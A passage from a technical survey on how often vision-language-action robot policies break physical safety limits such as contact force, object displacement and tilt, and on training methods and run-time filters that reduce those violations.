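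When developers add noise to images after recording, the commands still come from a demonstrator who saw the scene clearly and kept 3 cm away from the post. Someone steering by the noisy images would probably leave more room, since 2 cm of noise requires 6 cm of clearance to keep contact as rare as before. Likelihood training on the altered images still rewards 3 cm. To teach the wider clearance, developers would have to collect demonstrations from people who see what the robot sees, or add the clearance to the training objective.

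Training on altered images also does not prepare a model for a push, because it changes the view but not the arm position. A push moves the arm to a new position, and the model needs examples of how to return from there. Injecting noise during the demonstrations can provide these examples for small deviations. However, examples of returning from 2 cm away do not show the model how to return from 10 cm away if that path leads past an obstacle.

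## How often do current models violate physical limits?

On two widely used simulated benchmarks, current VLAs break at least one physical safety condition in about 22% of tabletop trials and 51% of kitchen trials. Fan and colleagues measured these averages across 24 policies in SafeVLA-Bench. The conditions mostly concern contact force, displaced objects and tilted loads. None is a joint position limit or a collision margin, so the benchmark measures only indirectly how often policies break the limits defined at the start.

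### What SafeVLA-Bench counts

Fan and colleagues ran each policy on existing LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 tasks, recorded forces, positions and torques, and scored the recordings afterwards. Eighteen policies completed 800 trials each on LIBERO, and nine completed 900 each on RoboCasa-365. This makes 27 policy-benchmark entries, with three policies tested on both benchmarks.

A trial is safe if it breaks none of the conditions that apply to its task. Each percentage below pools all policies and covers only the trials where its condition applies.

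| Condition | Broken when | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm–furniture contact | force reaches 200 N | not measured | 35.6% |
| Held object–furniture contact | force reaches 200 N | not measured | 1.0% |
| Peak force over all contacts | force reaches 200 N | 12.2% | 40.3% |
| Bystander displacement | object moves 5 mm | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Tilt during transport | held object tilts 15° | 13.4% | 46.9% |
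| Grasp slip | held object slips 2 cm | 0% | not measured |
| Joint torque | any joint reaches 87 N·m | 0% | 0% |
| Self-collision | arm touches itself | 1.9% | 3.6% |

The 200 N threshold comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. The 87 N·m threshold is the Panda's torque limit for joints 1–4, but the benchmark applies it to all seven joints. A wrist joint rated at 12 N·m could therefore carry seven times its limit and still pass.

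About five of the eight conditions apply to a typical task. For example, the tilt condition does not apply when the robot has to slide a bottle into a wine rack or carry an empty bowl. If a condition does not apply to one part of a task, the benchmark ignores that condition for the whole trial, so it can miss violations in the other parts.

The benchmark reports four numbers:

- The success rate is the share of trials that complete the task.
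- The safety rate is the share of trials that break no applicable condition.
- The success-but-unsafe rate is the share of all trials that complete the task and break at least one condition. Dividing it by the success rate gives the share of successes that are unsafe.
- The Violation Severity Index measures how far the worst violation went.

For a measured value x above its threshold τ, the severity is

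v = min(1, (x − τ)/(s − τ)),

where s marks a clearly severe violation and is usually twice the threshold. A force of 201 N scores 0.005, 300 N scores 0.5, and anything from 400 N upwards scores 1. A self-collision always scores 1. The index averages the worst score of each trial, and safe trials count as zero.

### Tabletop and kitchen results

Fifteen of the 18 LIBERO policies completed more than 90% of their trials but broke a condition in 18–28% of them. The safest, VLA-Adapter, completed 97.6% of its trials and broke a condition in 18.0%. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 completed more tasks than OpenVLA (94.2% against 69.4%) but had a lower safety rate (72.0% against 77.4%).

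OpenVLA had the lowest success-but-unsafe rate, 10.8%, partly because it completed so few tasks. The rate doesn't count violations in failed trials, so a policy that failed every task would score 0% no matter how unsafe it was. About 39% of OpenVLA's failed trials also broke a safety condition.

The type of violation varied with the task. On LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot picks up a bowl among other objects, 98% of the violations in π0.5's unsafe successes were bystander displacements. On LIBERO-Goal, 70% involved excessive force. LIBERO-Goal also had the widest gap between average success (94.7%) and average safety (68.3%).

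In the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of successes were unsafe, depending on the policy. π0 had the lowest share of unsafe successes but the highest severity index of the nine policies, 0.318. It completed only 32.4% of its trials.

### More successes, but no higher safety rate

Five of the kitchen policies ran on the same set of random seeds, so their results are directly comparable. Their success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while their safety rates all fell between 48.9% and 52.0%. The full outcomes of the least and most successful of the five show how this can happen:

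| Outcome | GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 23.1% | 44.2% |
| Unsafe success | 20.0% | 37.7% |
| Safe failure | 28.9% | 5.9% |
| Unsafe failure | 28.0% | 12.2% |

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed nearly twice as many tasks safely as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, but also nearly twice as many unsafely. The two models had almost the same overall safety rate because about half of Xiaomi's successes were safe, as were about half of GigaWorld's failures. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is still clearly the better choice for a user who needs tasks done safely.

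Across 18,000 trials, failures broke a condition more often than successes did (58% versus 22%). *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark with 13 safety categories, likewise reports that weaker models fail more dangerously rather than more cautiously.

Part of that difference comes from the tasks, since the kitchen tasks produce both more failures and more violations. Within a single task suite, success is a weak guide to safety. In a random pair of policies, the one with more successes is also safer only about two thirds of the time. The most successful policy was also the safest in two of the five suites.

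### Tasks on which every policy breaks a condition

To find violations that may come from the way a task is set up, Fan and colleagues looked for the policy with the smallest share of unsafe successes on each task. They considered the 58 tasks that at least three policies could complete. On 26 of them, even the best policy had some unsafe successes, and on four, more than half of its successes were unsafe:

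- moving an object from a drawer to the counter (100%)
- a knob task in LIBERO-Goal (89.5%)
- moving an object from the counter to a cabinet (76.7%)
- turning on a microwave (57.1%).

The knob task makes up a tenth of LIBERO-Goal's trials, so it probably accounts for about nine points of that suite's 32% unsafe rate.

These results do not prove that the violations are unavoidable. Pressing a microwave button does not require 200 N, roughly the weight of 20 kg. The policies may all push too hard, perhaps because they learned from similar demonstrations, or the simulator may exaggerate the force. Researchers could test whether a safe solution exists by running a motion planner with a force limit.

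### Brief impacts and lasting displacement

Because force violations are usually brief, Fan and colleagues rescored the trials, counting a force violation only if it lasted at least two control steps (100 ms). This removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365. By this count, the fifteen most successful LIBERO policies were unsafe in 10–22% of trials, and 26–46% of successful kitchen trials were unsafe.

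It is debatable whether the brief peaks should count. A 50 ms impact can break a glass, but the MuJoCo simulator computes contact only once per step, which smooths out short peaks. The researchers caution that the force values are partly simulator artefacts. The peak-force condition also covers contacts between two objects that the robot is not touching.

Displaced objects stay in violation much longer, with a median of 42 steps on LIBERO and 47 on RoboCasa-365, both more than two seconds. This is partly because the benchmark measures each object's distance from its starting point, so a cup that the arm nudges by 6 mm remains in violation until something pushes it back. A tilted load is more of a continuing hazard, because a cup can keep spilling while it stays tilted.

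The contact force also crosses the threshold with little warning, so a safeguard triggered by rising force may have only one control step to respond.

### How much depends on the thresholds

The thresholds have a large effect on the share of unsafe trials:

| Thresholds | LIBERO, unsafe | RoboCasa-365, unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 21.9% | 50.9% |
| Force 100 N | 39.1% | 73.7% |
| Force 500 N | 13.0% | 23.2% |
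| Displacement 50 mm | 15.5% | 50.7% |
| Tilt 30° | 20.9% | 47.0% |
| All relaxed | 5.1% | 18.2% |

The last row combines 500 N, 50 mm, 30° and a torque threshold of 176 N·m. The figure of "about 22% unsafe" therefore describes LIBERO under one set of thresholds, and another defensible set could halve or nearly double it. The ranking of the policies is more stable. Under moderate changes, the top policy stayed the same in 72 of 90 comparisons, although in 33 of the 90 the change affected no policy's score.

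The benchmark also uses the same threshold for every object, although a 200 N contact may destroy a wine glass and leave a wooden counter unmarked.

### A small test on a real arm

Fan and colleagues also tested SmolVLA, one of the LIBERO policies, on a low-cost SO-101 arm. They fine-tuned it on 200 demonstrations and had it pick up four kinds of package and put them in a box, with ten trials of each. It succeeded in 26 of the 40 trials, but four of those successes were unsafe. In all four, the package slipped or fell before the intended release but still landed in the box, and in one the robot also displaced another object.

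Four out of 26 is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 34%. The arm had no calibrated force sensing, so one of the researchers judged the trials from video and scored only displacement and grasp stability.

The LIBERO simulations contained no grasp-slip violations, but in the pilot the real arm's grasp failed in 6 of the 28 trials in which it lifted the package. The two tests use different criteria, since the simulated condition requires a 2 cm drop while the gripper is still in contact and the video condition counts any visible slide or early fall. Even so, the simulated 0% is weak evidence that a real gripper will hold its load.

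### Do some action heads violate fewer limits?

The LIBERO results include models with most of the action heads described earlier. The fourth column below is the success-but-unsafe rate divided by the success rate.

| Model | Action head | Success | Unsafe share of successes | Safety | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | binned tokens | 69.4% | 15.6% | 77.4% | 0.174 |
| π0-FAST | FAST tokens | 86.6% | 17.3% | 71.8% | 0.214 |
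| π0 | flow matching | 93.9% | 20.4% | 77.5% | 0.140 |
| π0.5 | flow matching | 96.6% | 22.2% | 77.6% | 0.147 |
| Cosmos-Policy | diffusion | 95.2% | 22.6% | 77.1% | 0.147 |
| UniVLA | latent action codes | 94.8% | 18.0% | 79.5% | 0.127 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | direct regression | 97.8% | 18.5% | 80.1% | 0.122 |

The two token models have the most severe violations but the smallest shares of unsafe successes. Those small shares may be a selection effect, because a weak model mainly completes the easier tasks.

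π0 and π0-FAST come closest to a controlled comparison, since they belong to the same family of models and differ in how they produce actions. π0's safety rate is nearly six points higher. Almost all of this gap comes from the long tasks, where π0-FAST exceeded the force threshold in 51.5% of trials and hit itself in 18.5%. On the other three suites, the two models average 82.2% and 81.5%. π0-FAST also completed far fewer of the long tasks, so its violations there may be a consequence of getting lost in the task, whatever the cause of that was.

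This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training objective because the models also differ in their pretrained networks, training data, chunk lengths and fine-tuning. To isolate it, researchers would have to train the same network on the same data with different losses, including one that incorporates the limits, and count the violations. The two LIBERO policies trained with reinforcement learning had safety rates of 76.4% and 78.2%, no better than most of the others. Preference training on the benchmark's safety labels made π0.5 safer on LIBERO-Spatial.

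### Other benchmarks count different things

In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) end a trial and count it as a failure as soon as the robot touches a listed object or grips something too hard, so every success they report is safe by their rules. They fine-tuned eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, and π0.5 did best overall. Among familiar obstacles on a table, it succeeded in 58.0% of trials and collided in 2.7%. Most of the remaining trials failed without a collision, for example because the robot stopped, oscillated until time ran out or picked up the wrong object.

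Collisions were more common when the obstacle was an unfamiliar object held by a simulated human hand. π0.5 collided in 10.0% of these trials and succeeded in 51.3%. A conventional motion planner with full knowledge of the scene had no collisions and succeeded in 87.0%, so most of these tasks had a safe solution.

When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects on the table, the collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%, while the success rate barely changed. If each figure covers their standard 150 trials, collisions rose from about four to nine or ten, which could be chance.

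*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) counts violations per opportunity. If one policy grasps ten objects and drops two, while another grasps one object and drops it, the second has fewer violations but a higher rate per grasp (100% against 20%). The software checks rules about the order of events, such as "after grasping an object, hold it steadily until release". It resets after a recovery, so it can record several violations in one trial. Some of the rules concern hygiene, such as keeping a gripper that has touched raw food away from a clean bowl. Across seven policies on RoboCasa-365 and LIBERO, *SafeManip* too found that higher task success did not necessarily mean safer execution.

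*MANIGUARD* separates safe behaviour from inactivity. Each of its 200 household tasks has a safety rule that is independent of the goal. Without fine-tuning, π0.5 engaged with the task's objects in only 41% of trials and broke the rule in 54% of those, or 22% of all trials. Most of the 78% of trials without a violation were ones in which it never engaged with the objects. After fine-tuning, it engaged in 84% of trials and broke the rule in 21% of those, or 18% of all trials. The overall violation rate changed little, although the rate among trials where the policy engaged fell by more than half.

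Across the fine-tuned policies, between 21% and 42% of active trials still broke the rule, as did 6–21% of the successful trials in the benchmark. Inactivity has little effect on SafeVLA-Bench's figures, because in 70 of its 81 combinations of policy and task suite, the robot touched something in every trial.

OopsieVerse, the damage simulator by Balaji and colleagues, also covers heat and liquid. According to Fan and colleagues, it counts a task as safely completed only if every object's health score stays above 95. Because each object has its own damage parameters, the same bump can ruin a glass and leave a pan intact, but someone has to set those parameters by hand. *SafeStage* (2026) argues that simple collision counts cannot reliably capture unsafe successes, because manipulation requires contact. It scores safety before, during and after manipulation.

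The percentages from these benchmarks are not comparable. Touching a bottle lightly ends a trial in LIBERO-Safety, counts as a violation in SafeVLA-Bench only if the bottle moves by 5 mm or the force reaches 200 N, and may cause no damage in OopsieVerse.

### Joint-limit violations remain uncounted

None of the figures above counts joint-limit violations, and no direct count for VLAs appears to have been published. Two studies come close. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) restricts one joint during LIBERO tasks, either locking it or narrowing its range to as little as 3% of normal. At 5%, joint 1 of the Panda could move only 0.145 rad to either side of its current angle. The study measures how many tasks the policy still completes, but not how often it tries to move the joint beyond the narrowed range.

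*WOLF-VLA* (2026), a paper on training humanoid robots, compares each joint's range of motion with that of a reference movement. The range is the largest angle minus the smallest, so it does not show which angles the joint reached. For example, if the reference moves joint 1 of the Panda from 2.50 to 2.85 rad and the policy moves it from 2.60 to 2.95 rad, both ranges are 0.35 rad and the error is zero, even though the policy has exceeded the joint's limit of 2.8973 rad.

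Counting such violations should be quick if the recordings include the joint angles. As a test, Fan and colleagues added a ninth condition, a bound on contact torque, and scored 600 stored trials in 1.3 seconds without rerunning the policies. They left this condition out of the main results because they could not justify its threshold. The manufacturer publishes the joint limits, so counting joint-limit violations does not have this problem.

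A simulator may stop a joint at its limit, as a mechanical stop would, so the angle never exceeds the limit even if the policy keeps commanding motion past it. A useful count of violations would therefore include every step in which a joint presses against its stop. On a real Panda arm, researchers could also count how often the controller aborts a motion because a command breaks a limit.

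## Do more data, larger models or safety terms in training solve the problem?

In most of the tests below, adding demonstrations or penalising violations during training reduces the violation rate, but neither has brought it to zero. No published study appears to have varied model size alone and counted violations.

### The case for scale

A policy that has seen an obstacle in a thousand places should misjudge the obstacle's position less often in a new place. In the earlier example of a gripper with 3 cm of clearance, cutting the error from 2 cm to 1 cm made contact at a given step fifty times less likely. Larger vision networks might provide some of that improvement.

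Developers can also collect data on how to recover from mistakes. *DevGRU* (2026) describes a navigation system for mobile robots whose first version learns only from collision-free runs. The researchers then reproduce the collisions that this version causes, compute a collision-free path for each one, and train the next version on those paths. This resembles DAgger, except that software provides the corrections instead of a person.

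In the LIBERO-Safety benchmark, Cui and colleagues raised the number of demonstrations for OpenVLA-OFT from 50 to 500 per task. Task performance improved and the collision rate fell, but some collisions remained.

Wei and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for a model trained only to imitate. With the obstacle in a new place, the 46.0% rate of collisions and close approaches given earlier for 40 demonstrations fell to 29.5% with 80 and was 31.0% with 120. The rate did not fall between 80 and 120 demonstrations, and three noisy measurements can't establish a trend. Even if every further tripling of the data cut the rate by a third, as the step from 40 to 120 did, reaching 1% would take about 1.7 million demonstrations.

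Larger models were not consistently safer in SafeVLA-Bench either. The safest policy that Fan and colleagues tested on LIBERO was VLA-Adapter, which its developers present as a method for tiny models. SmolVLA, another small model, had one of the lowest safety rates, 72.9%. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, both with 7 billion parameters, fell in between. These models also differ in their data and action heads, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size itself. In the kitchen tasks, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 broke a condition in about half of its trials despite its very large dataset.

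### Adding clearance to the loss

Wei and colleagues tested a loss that includes the distance to the obstacle. They fine-tuned RDT-1B, a diffusion model with 1.2 billion parameters, to make a simulated Franka arm reach for one cube without coming too close to another.

A motion planner produced the demonstrations. It first planned a path to the target in a scene without an obstacle. Software then placed a cube where this path would hit the cube or pass within 10 cm of it, and the planner found a new, collision-free path. Only the new path went into the dataset.

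In each training step, the network predicts a clean chunk of 64 joint postures from a noisy one. Forward kinematics converts each posture into the positions of a few points on the arm, and the software computes each point's clearance d with the signed distance described earlier. The loss is then

L_total = L_MSE + λ L_geo,
L_geo = average of (δ − d)² over all points and steps with d < δ.

L_MSE is the usual squared error, and λ is the weight on a hinge penalty, which is zero while the clearance is at least δ and grows as the arm comes closer. Every operation is differentiable, so training can adjust the network's parameters to reduce the penalty.

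The penalty competes with imitation. Suppose a demonstrator kept 4 cm of clearance, δ is 10 cm, and both errors are measured in centimetres of clearance. The loss (d − 4)² + λ(10 − d)² is smallest at

d = (4 + 10λ)/(1 + λ),

which is 7 cm for λ = 1 and 8.8 cm for λ = 4. No finite weight gets it to 10 cm. The conflict is real in this dataset, because the smallest clearance in a demonstration averaged 6.57 cm and the default δ was 10 cm.

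Averaging only over points inside δ prevents the many safe points from diluting the penalty, but it also means the penalty can fall when the posture gets worse. One point that is 8 cm too close gives a penalty of 64. If a second point is 2 cm too close, the average falls to (64 + 4)/2 = 34. The gradient does not push the second point inside δ to produce this drop, but once that point is inside, the gradient pushes the first point away only half as hard.

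The model needs the obstacle's geometry only during training. At run time it receives camera images and an instruction, and nothing measures the clearance of the motion it outputs. The loss also has no term for joint limits, although a similar hinge on q − q_max would be easy to add for a model that outputs joint angles.

### How much the penalty helps

The next table uses δ = 10 cm and λ = 1. A safe success ends within 10 cm of the target and keeps more than 2 cm of clearance throughout.

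| Obstacle and number of demonstrations | Clearance below 2 cm, no penalty | With penalty | Safe success, no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted slightly, 40 | 29.50% | 7.50% | 22.00% | 43.50% |
| Moved elsewhere, 40 | 46.00% | 30.25% | 8.25% | 29.00% |
| Moved elsewhere, 80 | 29.50% | 21.00% | 13.50% | 23.25% |
| Moved elsewhere, 120 | 31.00% | 27.00% | 19.00% | 23.00% |

(Some percentages in the paper's running text differ slightly from those in its tables, which are the ones given here.)

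When the obstacle was moved elsewhere, training on 40 demonstrations with the penalty led to about as many close approaches as training on 120 without it. The arm also ended within 10 cm of the target in 37.75% of these runs, up from 15.00%, so the penalty did not simply make its movements more cautious. Wei and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps the network relate its visual input to the arm's geometry.

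The benefit shrank as the data grew. With 120 demonstrations, safe success rose by four points. That gain may be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval around each figure extends seven to eight points either way.

A heavier penalty had a larger effect on safety. These results are for 40 demonstrations with the obstacle moved elsewhere:

| δ | λ | Clearance below 2 cm | Within 10 cm of target | Safe success |
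|---|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 0 | 46.00% | 15.00% | 8.25% |
| 5 cm | 1 | 36.50% | 26.50% | 18.75% |
| 5 cm | 4 | 15.75% | 31.75% | 27.50% |
| 10 cm | 1 | 30.25% | 37.75% | 29.00% |
| 10 cm | 4 | 14.75% | 36.25% | 30.00% |
| 15 cm | 1 | 25.25% | 26.00% | 21.75% |
| 15 cm | 4 | 12.75% | 19.50% | 18.25% |

At δ = 10 cm, quadrupling the penalty weight λ halved the close approaches with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison of dataset sizes used only λ = 1, so a heavier penalty might have kept more of its benefit at 120 demonstrations.

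At the strongest setting, 51 of 400 runs still had less than 2 cm of clearance, and the arm reached the target less often. These results come from one simulated task with cubes, which even the best model completed safely in only 30% of runs. A stronger policy might respond differently.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

A clearance penalty scores predicted motions against recorded scenes. Reinforcement learning lets the policy act and scores what happens. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, used it to train a simulated mobile robot that finds objects in a home and picks them up. (SafeVLA is a training method, and SafeVLA-Bench is a separate project.)

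The policy receives a reward r for completing the task and a cost c of 1 whenever it breaks a safety rule. The rules cover events such as repeated collisions in a narrow corner, damage to fragile objects near the target, and contact with a hot stove. None of them is a joint limit or a collision margin. Training then solves

maximise J_r(θ) subject to J_C(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b,

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_C the expected total cost, b the budget, and γ a discount factor just below 1 that gives later events less weight.

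To handle the constraint, the method introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price per violation. In its usual form, the problem becomes

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0: −J_r(θ) + λ (J_C(θ) − b).

Training alternates between updating the two variables. While the average cost is above the budget, λ rises and violations are penalized more heavily. When the cost falls below the budget, λ decreases, which gives the task more weight in the policy's training.

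Zhang and colleagues compared the result with FLaRe, which fine-tunes a policy by reinforcement learning for task success alone:

| Task | Average cost, FLaRe | Average cost, SafeVLA | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.36 | 1.85 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Pick up an object | 7.08 | 0.37 | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Find and pick up | 43.36 | 8.08 | 60.5% | 63.7% |

The total cost over the three tasks fell by 83.6%, and the success rate rose slightly on each. No fixed penalty that met the budget reached the same success rate as the adjustable multiplier.

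Much of the gain came from training in hazardous scenes, because a policy can't learn from a penalty to avoid hazards it never meets. When the researchers trained the policy in simple one-room scenes without the dangerous arrangements, its cost on the first task was 5.01 and its success rate was only 64.5%.

For the first task, the budget was 2.32, a fifth of FLaRe's cost at the end of its training. Halving the budget lowered the cost to 1.16 and the success rate to 82%. With a budget of 5.80, the measured cost was 5.91, slightly over the limit. The policy also exceeded its budget in scenes whose colours, lighting or materials differed from those in training, with average costs between 2.49 and 3.21, though these were still far below FLaRe's.

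### Why a budget on the average permits violations

An expected cost of 2.32 is compatible with two violations in every single episode. It is also compatible with 99 clean episodes and one that contains 232 violations. For a cost C that is never negative, Markov's inequality gives

Pr[C ≥ c] ≤ E[C]/c.

With an expected cost of 2.32, at most 23% of episodes can have a cost of 10 or more. For a single violation (c = 1), the bound is above 100%, so the budget doesn't limit the share of episodes with a violation.

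In a small experiment, *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) trained a simulated car to reach a goal with a cost budget of 25, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier. One trained policy stayed within the budget on average, with a mean cost of 12.9 over 20 test episodes, but three of those episodes exceeded the budget, one with a cost above 100. In three of the six training runs, even the average was over the budget.

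Discounting weakens the constraint further. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start.

Developers could score each episode 1 if it contains any violation and 0 otherwise. The expected score is then the probability of a violation, and a limit of 1% allows violations in an average of one episode in a hundred. Developers would still have to estimate that probability from trials, and 300 independent episodes without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of about 1%.

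A budget of zero would rule out violations in principle, but a policy with a Gaussian output cannot meet it when a forbidden action is available, because the policy gives every action some probability. The multiplier would keep rising, and violations would become rarer without disappearing.

Zhang and colleagues also report a large improvement in the worst episodes, which the average hides. The highest cost of any FLaRe episode was 358, and they write that their method eliminated all episodes above 10. This is hard to reconcile with its average of 8.08 on the third task unless nearly every episode there came close to that limit, though the reported distribution may cover only some of the tasks. In scenes designed to make almost every attempt fail, the method's average cost was 2.20, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe, so it helped even when the robot could not complete its task.

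### Learning from pairs of successes

Preference training can use unsafe recordings, which plain likelihood training cannot. Fan and colleagues ran π0.5 eight times from each of 200 starting states on LIBERO-Spatial. Of the 1,600 runs, 1,577 completed the task, and 202 of those broke a safety condition, almost always by moving a bystander object more than 5 mm. The researchers formed 607 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe successful run from the same starting state.

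They trained on these pairs with a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method first developed for language models. Let L_θ(e) be the model's flow-matching error on episode e, and L_ref(e) the original model's error. For a safe episode e⁺ and an unsafe one e⁻, the loss is

log(1 + exp{β[(L_θ(e⁺) − L_ref(e⁺)) − (L_θ(e⁻) − L_ref(e⁻))]}) + λ L_θ(e⁺).

The first term falls when the model's fit to the safe episode improves relative to its fit to the unsafe one. The last term keeps the model close to the safe episode. The researchers set β to 200 and λ to 20.

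Each model then ran 200 test episodes from new starting states on the same ten tasks:

| Training | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original π0.5 | 99.5% | 85.0% |
| Imitation of random safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| Imitation focused on the two worst tasks | 99.5% | 88.0% |
| DPO, average of three seeds | 98.7% | 90.8% |

Filtering out the unsafe runs and imitating the rest hardly helped. About 87% of the successful runs were already safe, so the filtered data looked much like the original, and it contained no examples of what to avoid.

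The gain from DPO varied a lot between training runs, with safety rates of 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%. The weakest run had only seven fewer unsafe episodes out of 200 than the original model, a difference that could be due to chance. One run lowered the success rate to 97.0%.

The first term only trains the policy to rank one episode above another and does not contain the 5 mm threshold. Its effect on training fades once the ranking is clear. At β = 200, an error gap of 0.02 in the right direction reduces that effect to under 4% of its initial strength, even if the policy still moves objects too far.

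The method also depends on the policy sometimes succeeding safely. On one of the ten tasks, three starting states produced unsafe successes but no safe ones, so they yielded no pairs. The kitchen task of moving an object from a drawer to the counter would yield no pairs either, because every successful run of every policy broke a condition. Fan and colleagues tested one model on one suite and note that transfer to other kinds of violation remains untested.

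### Constraints at every noise level

A safety term for a diffusion model has to account for the noise level. Wei and colleagues apply their penalty to the network's estimate of the clean chunk, with the same weight at every noise level. When the input is almost pure noise, that estimate can be an average of several routes, so the term may penalize a collision that would not occur in the finished motion.

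Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Diffusion Models for Trajectory Optimization*, introduced a different scheme, which Li and Beeson (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Model with Problem Constraints for Trajectory Optimization*, developed further. Their method takes one denoising step during training and measures how far the slightly less noisy trajectory breaks the constraints. Even a correct trajectory breaks them when noise is added, so the loss divides by the average violation μ that a correct trajectory shows at the same noise level:

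L = L_diffusion + λ L_violation/μ.

Violations therefore count most near the end of denoising, when little noise remains.

On a simulated tabletop task, this raised the share of trajectories that met every constraint from 0.85% to 5.83%. The average size of the violations did not improve (4.80 compared with 4.73). On a harder task with two cars, the share rose from zero to 0.04%, and the average violation fell from 10.99 to 2.72. Training took 14–55 hours instead of 3–8.

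The 0.85% is also evidence about data, because the ordinary diffusion model learned from 237,000 tabletop trajectories that all met the constraints. But a solver had optimised those trajectories for speed, so they could pass very close to obstacles, where a small error causes a collision. Demonstrations by a cautious human operator would leave more room for error. The 0.85% also includes only trajectories that ended at their goal. Li and Beeson pass the model's samples to a conventional solver, which turns them into valid trajectories.

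Some developers try to improve how well the model represents physics instead of penalising violations. *PDRVLA* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a module that learns to predict features of future images, depth and optical flow (the apparent motion of each point in the image). The action head receives the module's output, so the robot does not have to generate video while it works. Predicting depth could plausibly help a model estimate clearance, but the headline results are success rates, such as 99.3% on LIBERO, not counts of violations. The prediction targets also do not include joint limits.

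### Can anyone verify that a VLA reasons physically?

High success rates may suggest that a model has learned enough physics to avoid violations. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models Cannot Be Verified to Perform Physical Reasoning*, dispute that inference. They separate what a model knows about the meaning of a scene, z_sem, from physical properties such as mass and friction, z_phys. In their view, VLA research assumes that

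π(a | z_sem, z_phys) ≈ π(a | z_sem),

so that a policy which understands the scene and the instruction can choose the right action without separate knowledge of the physics.

They argue that success rates cannot test this. A robot that lifts a new cup may have adapted its grip to the cup's weight, or the cup may have weighed about as much as those in the training data. An object new to the robot's dataset may be familiar from the pretraining images. Because benchmarks contain only feasible instructions, they do not show whether fine-tuning has damaged the pretrained model's ability to recognise impossible or dangerous ones.

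This is a sound criticism of success rates, but the title claims more than the argument supports. Chen and colleagues propose tests that could settle the question. Researchers would keep the instruction and the kind of object the same but vary the object's mass, friction or position so that success requires a different action. For example, they could check whether a model can identify "the heavier cup", and then whether it handles that cup correctly. The paper's stated aim is to show that nobody has properly tested the assumption, not to refute it.

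A few experiments already come close to testing physical generalisation. When Wei and colleagues moved the obstacle but kept the target and instruction fixed, their imitation-trained model often failed to adjust. According to Wang and colleagues, an analysis by Xu (2026) found that several VLAs encode physical properties weakly and do not reliably adapt their motions to an object's mass. These results are evidence against physical generalisation in particular models, so the question can be tested.

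Chen and colleagues also claim, too strongly, that pretraining on images and text cannot teach a model about mass or friction, regardless of scale. A photograph does not determine an object's mass, but a model can learn that a steel pan usually weighs more than a plastic one. Fine-tuning then adds recordings of real motion, and a policy that receives past observations could estimate a load from how the arm responds. The claim is more convincing for objects that look identical in a single image, such as a full and an empty carton.

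Researchers can count how often a model violates joint limits and collision margins without deciding whether it reasons physically. But the count applies only to the test conditions, and a model that succeeded by matching familiar scenes may do much worse when the load, friction or obstacle changes.

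## What can enforce the limits at run time, and on what does each guarantee depend?

A safety filter sits between the model and the joint controller and changes or blocks commands that would break a constraint. Developers can add one to an existing VLA without retraining it. The simplest filters compare each command with a fixed limit. Stronger ones also use the arm's measured state, a model of its motion and the positions of obstacles, and their guarantees depend on the accuracy of all three.

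Developers often leave filters out. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) notes that OpenVLA's deployment script sends the model's outputs to the motors without checking any bounds.

### Clipping and rate limits

Clipping replaces a target outside the permitted range with the nearest value inside it. If joint 1 of the Panda is at 2.85 rad, a step of +0.05 rad would put the target at 2.90 rad, so clipping reduces it to the joint's limit of 2.8973 rad. A rate limit restricts how far the target may move in one step. At 20 commands per second, the joint's top speed of 2.175 rad/s allows 0.109 rad per step.

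Together they keep every target within the allowed range, although a fast joint can still overshoot its target. The two limits can also conflict. Suppose a push has left joint 1 at 2.95 rad, and the rate limit is 0.03 rad per step. Clipping sets the target to 2.8973 rad, and the rate limit then raises it to 2.92 rad, which is outside the range. Gupta's open-source tool, SafeContract, therefore clips a second time. In this example, the second clip brings the target back within the position limit, but the resulting move exceeds the rate limit.

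SafeContract can also set its bounds from demonstrations using conformal prediction, a statistical method. It sets aside a fifth of the demonstration episodes and scores how unusual their actions are. It places the bound at the (1 − α)(1 + 1/n) quantile of the n scores. For 100 scores and α = 5%, that is the 96th smallest. If new demonstrations come from the same source, at least 95% of them should fall within the bounds. Gupta measured 97.9% on held-out data, with bounds 25% tighter than a common rule of four standard deviations.

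That figure is the share of demonstrated actions that fall within the bounds. It doesn't measure whether actions within the bounds are safe. In the dataset by Wei and colleagues, the arm passes within 5 cm of the obstacle in almost a third of the episodes, so bounds that cover those episodes also allow the arm to pass that close. Separate bounds for each joint also allow combinations that nobody demonstrated, such as the blend of two safe postures that made the two-joint arm hit the post.

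Gupta ran three policies in simulation with and without the tool. The success rate fell from 58% to 57% for a diffusion policy and from 56.5% to 54.5% for VQ-BeT, a token model, with 200 runs per condition. For ACT it fell from 62% to 56%, with 50 runs per condition. None of these drops is statistically significant, but the ACT result is compatible with a loss of up to about 25 percentage points.

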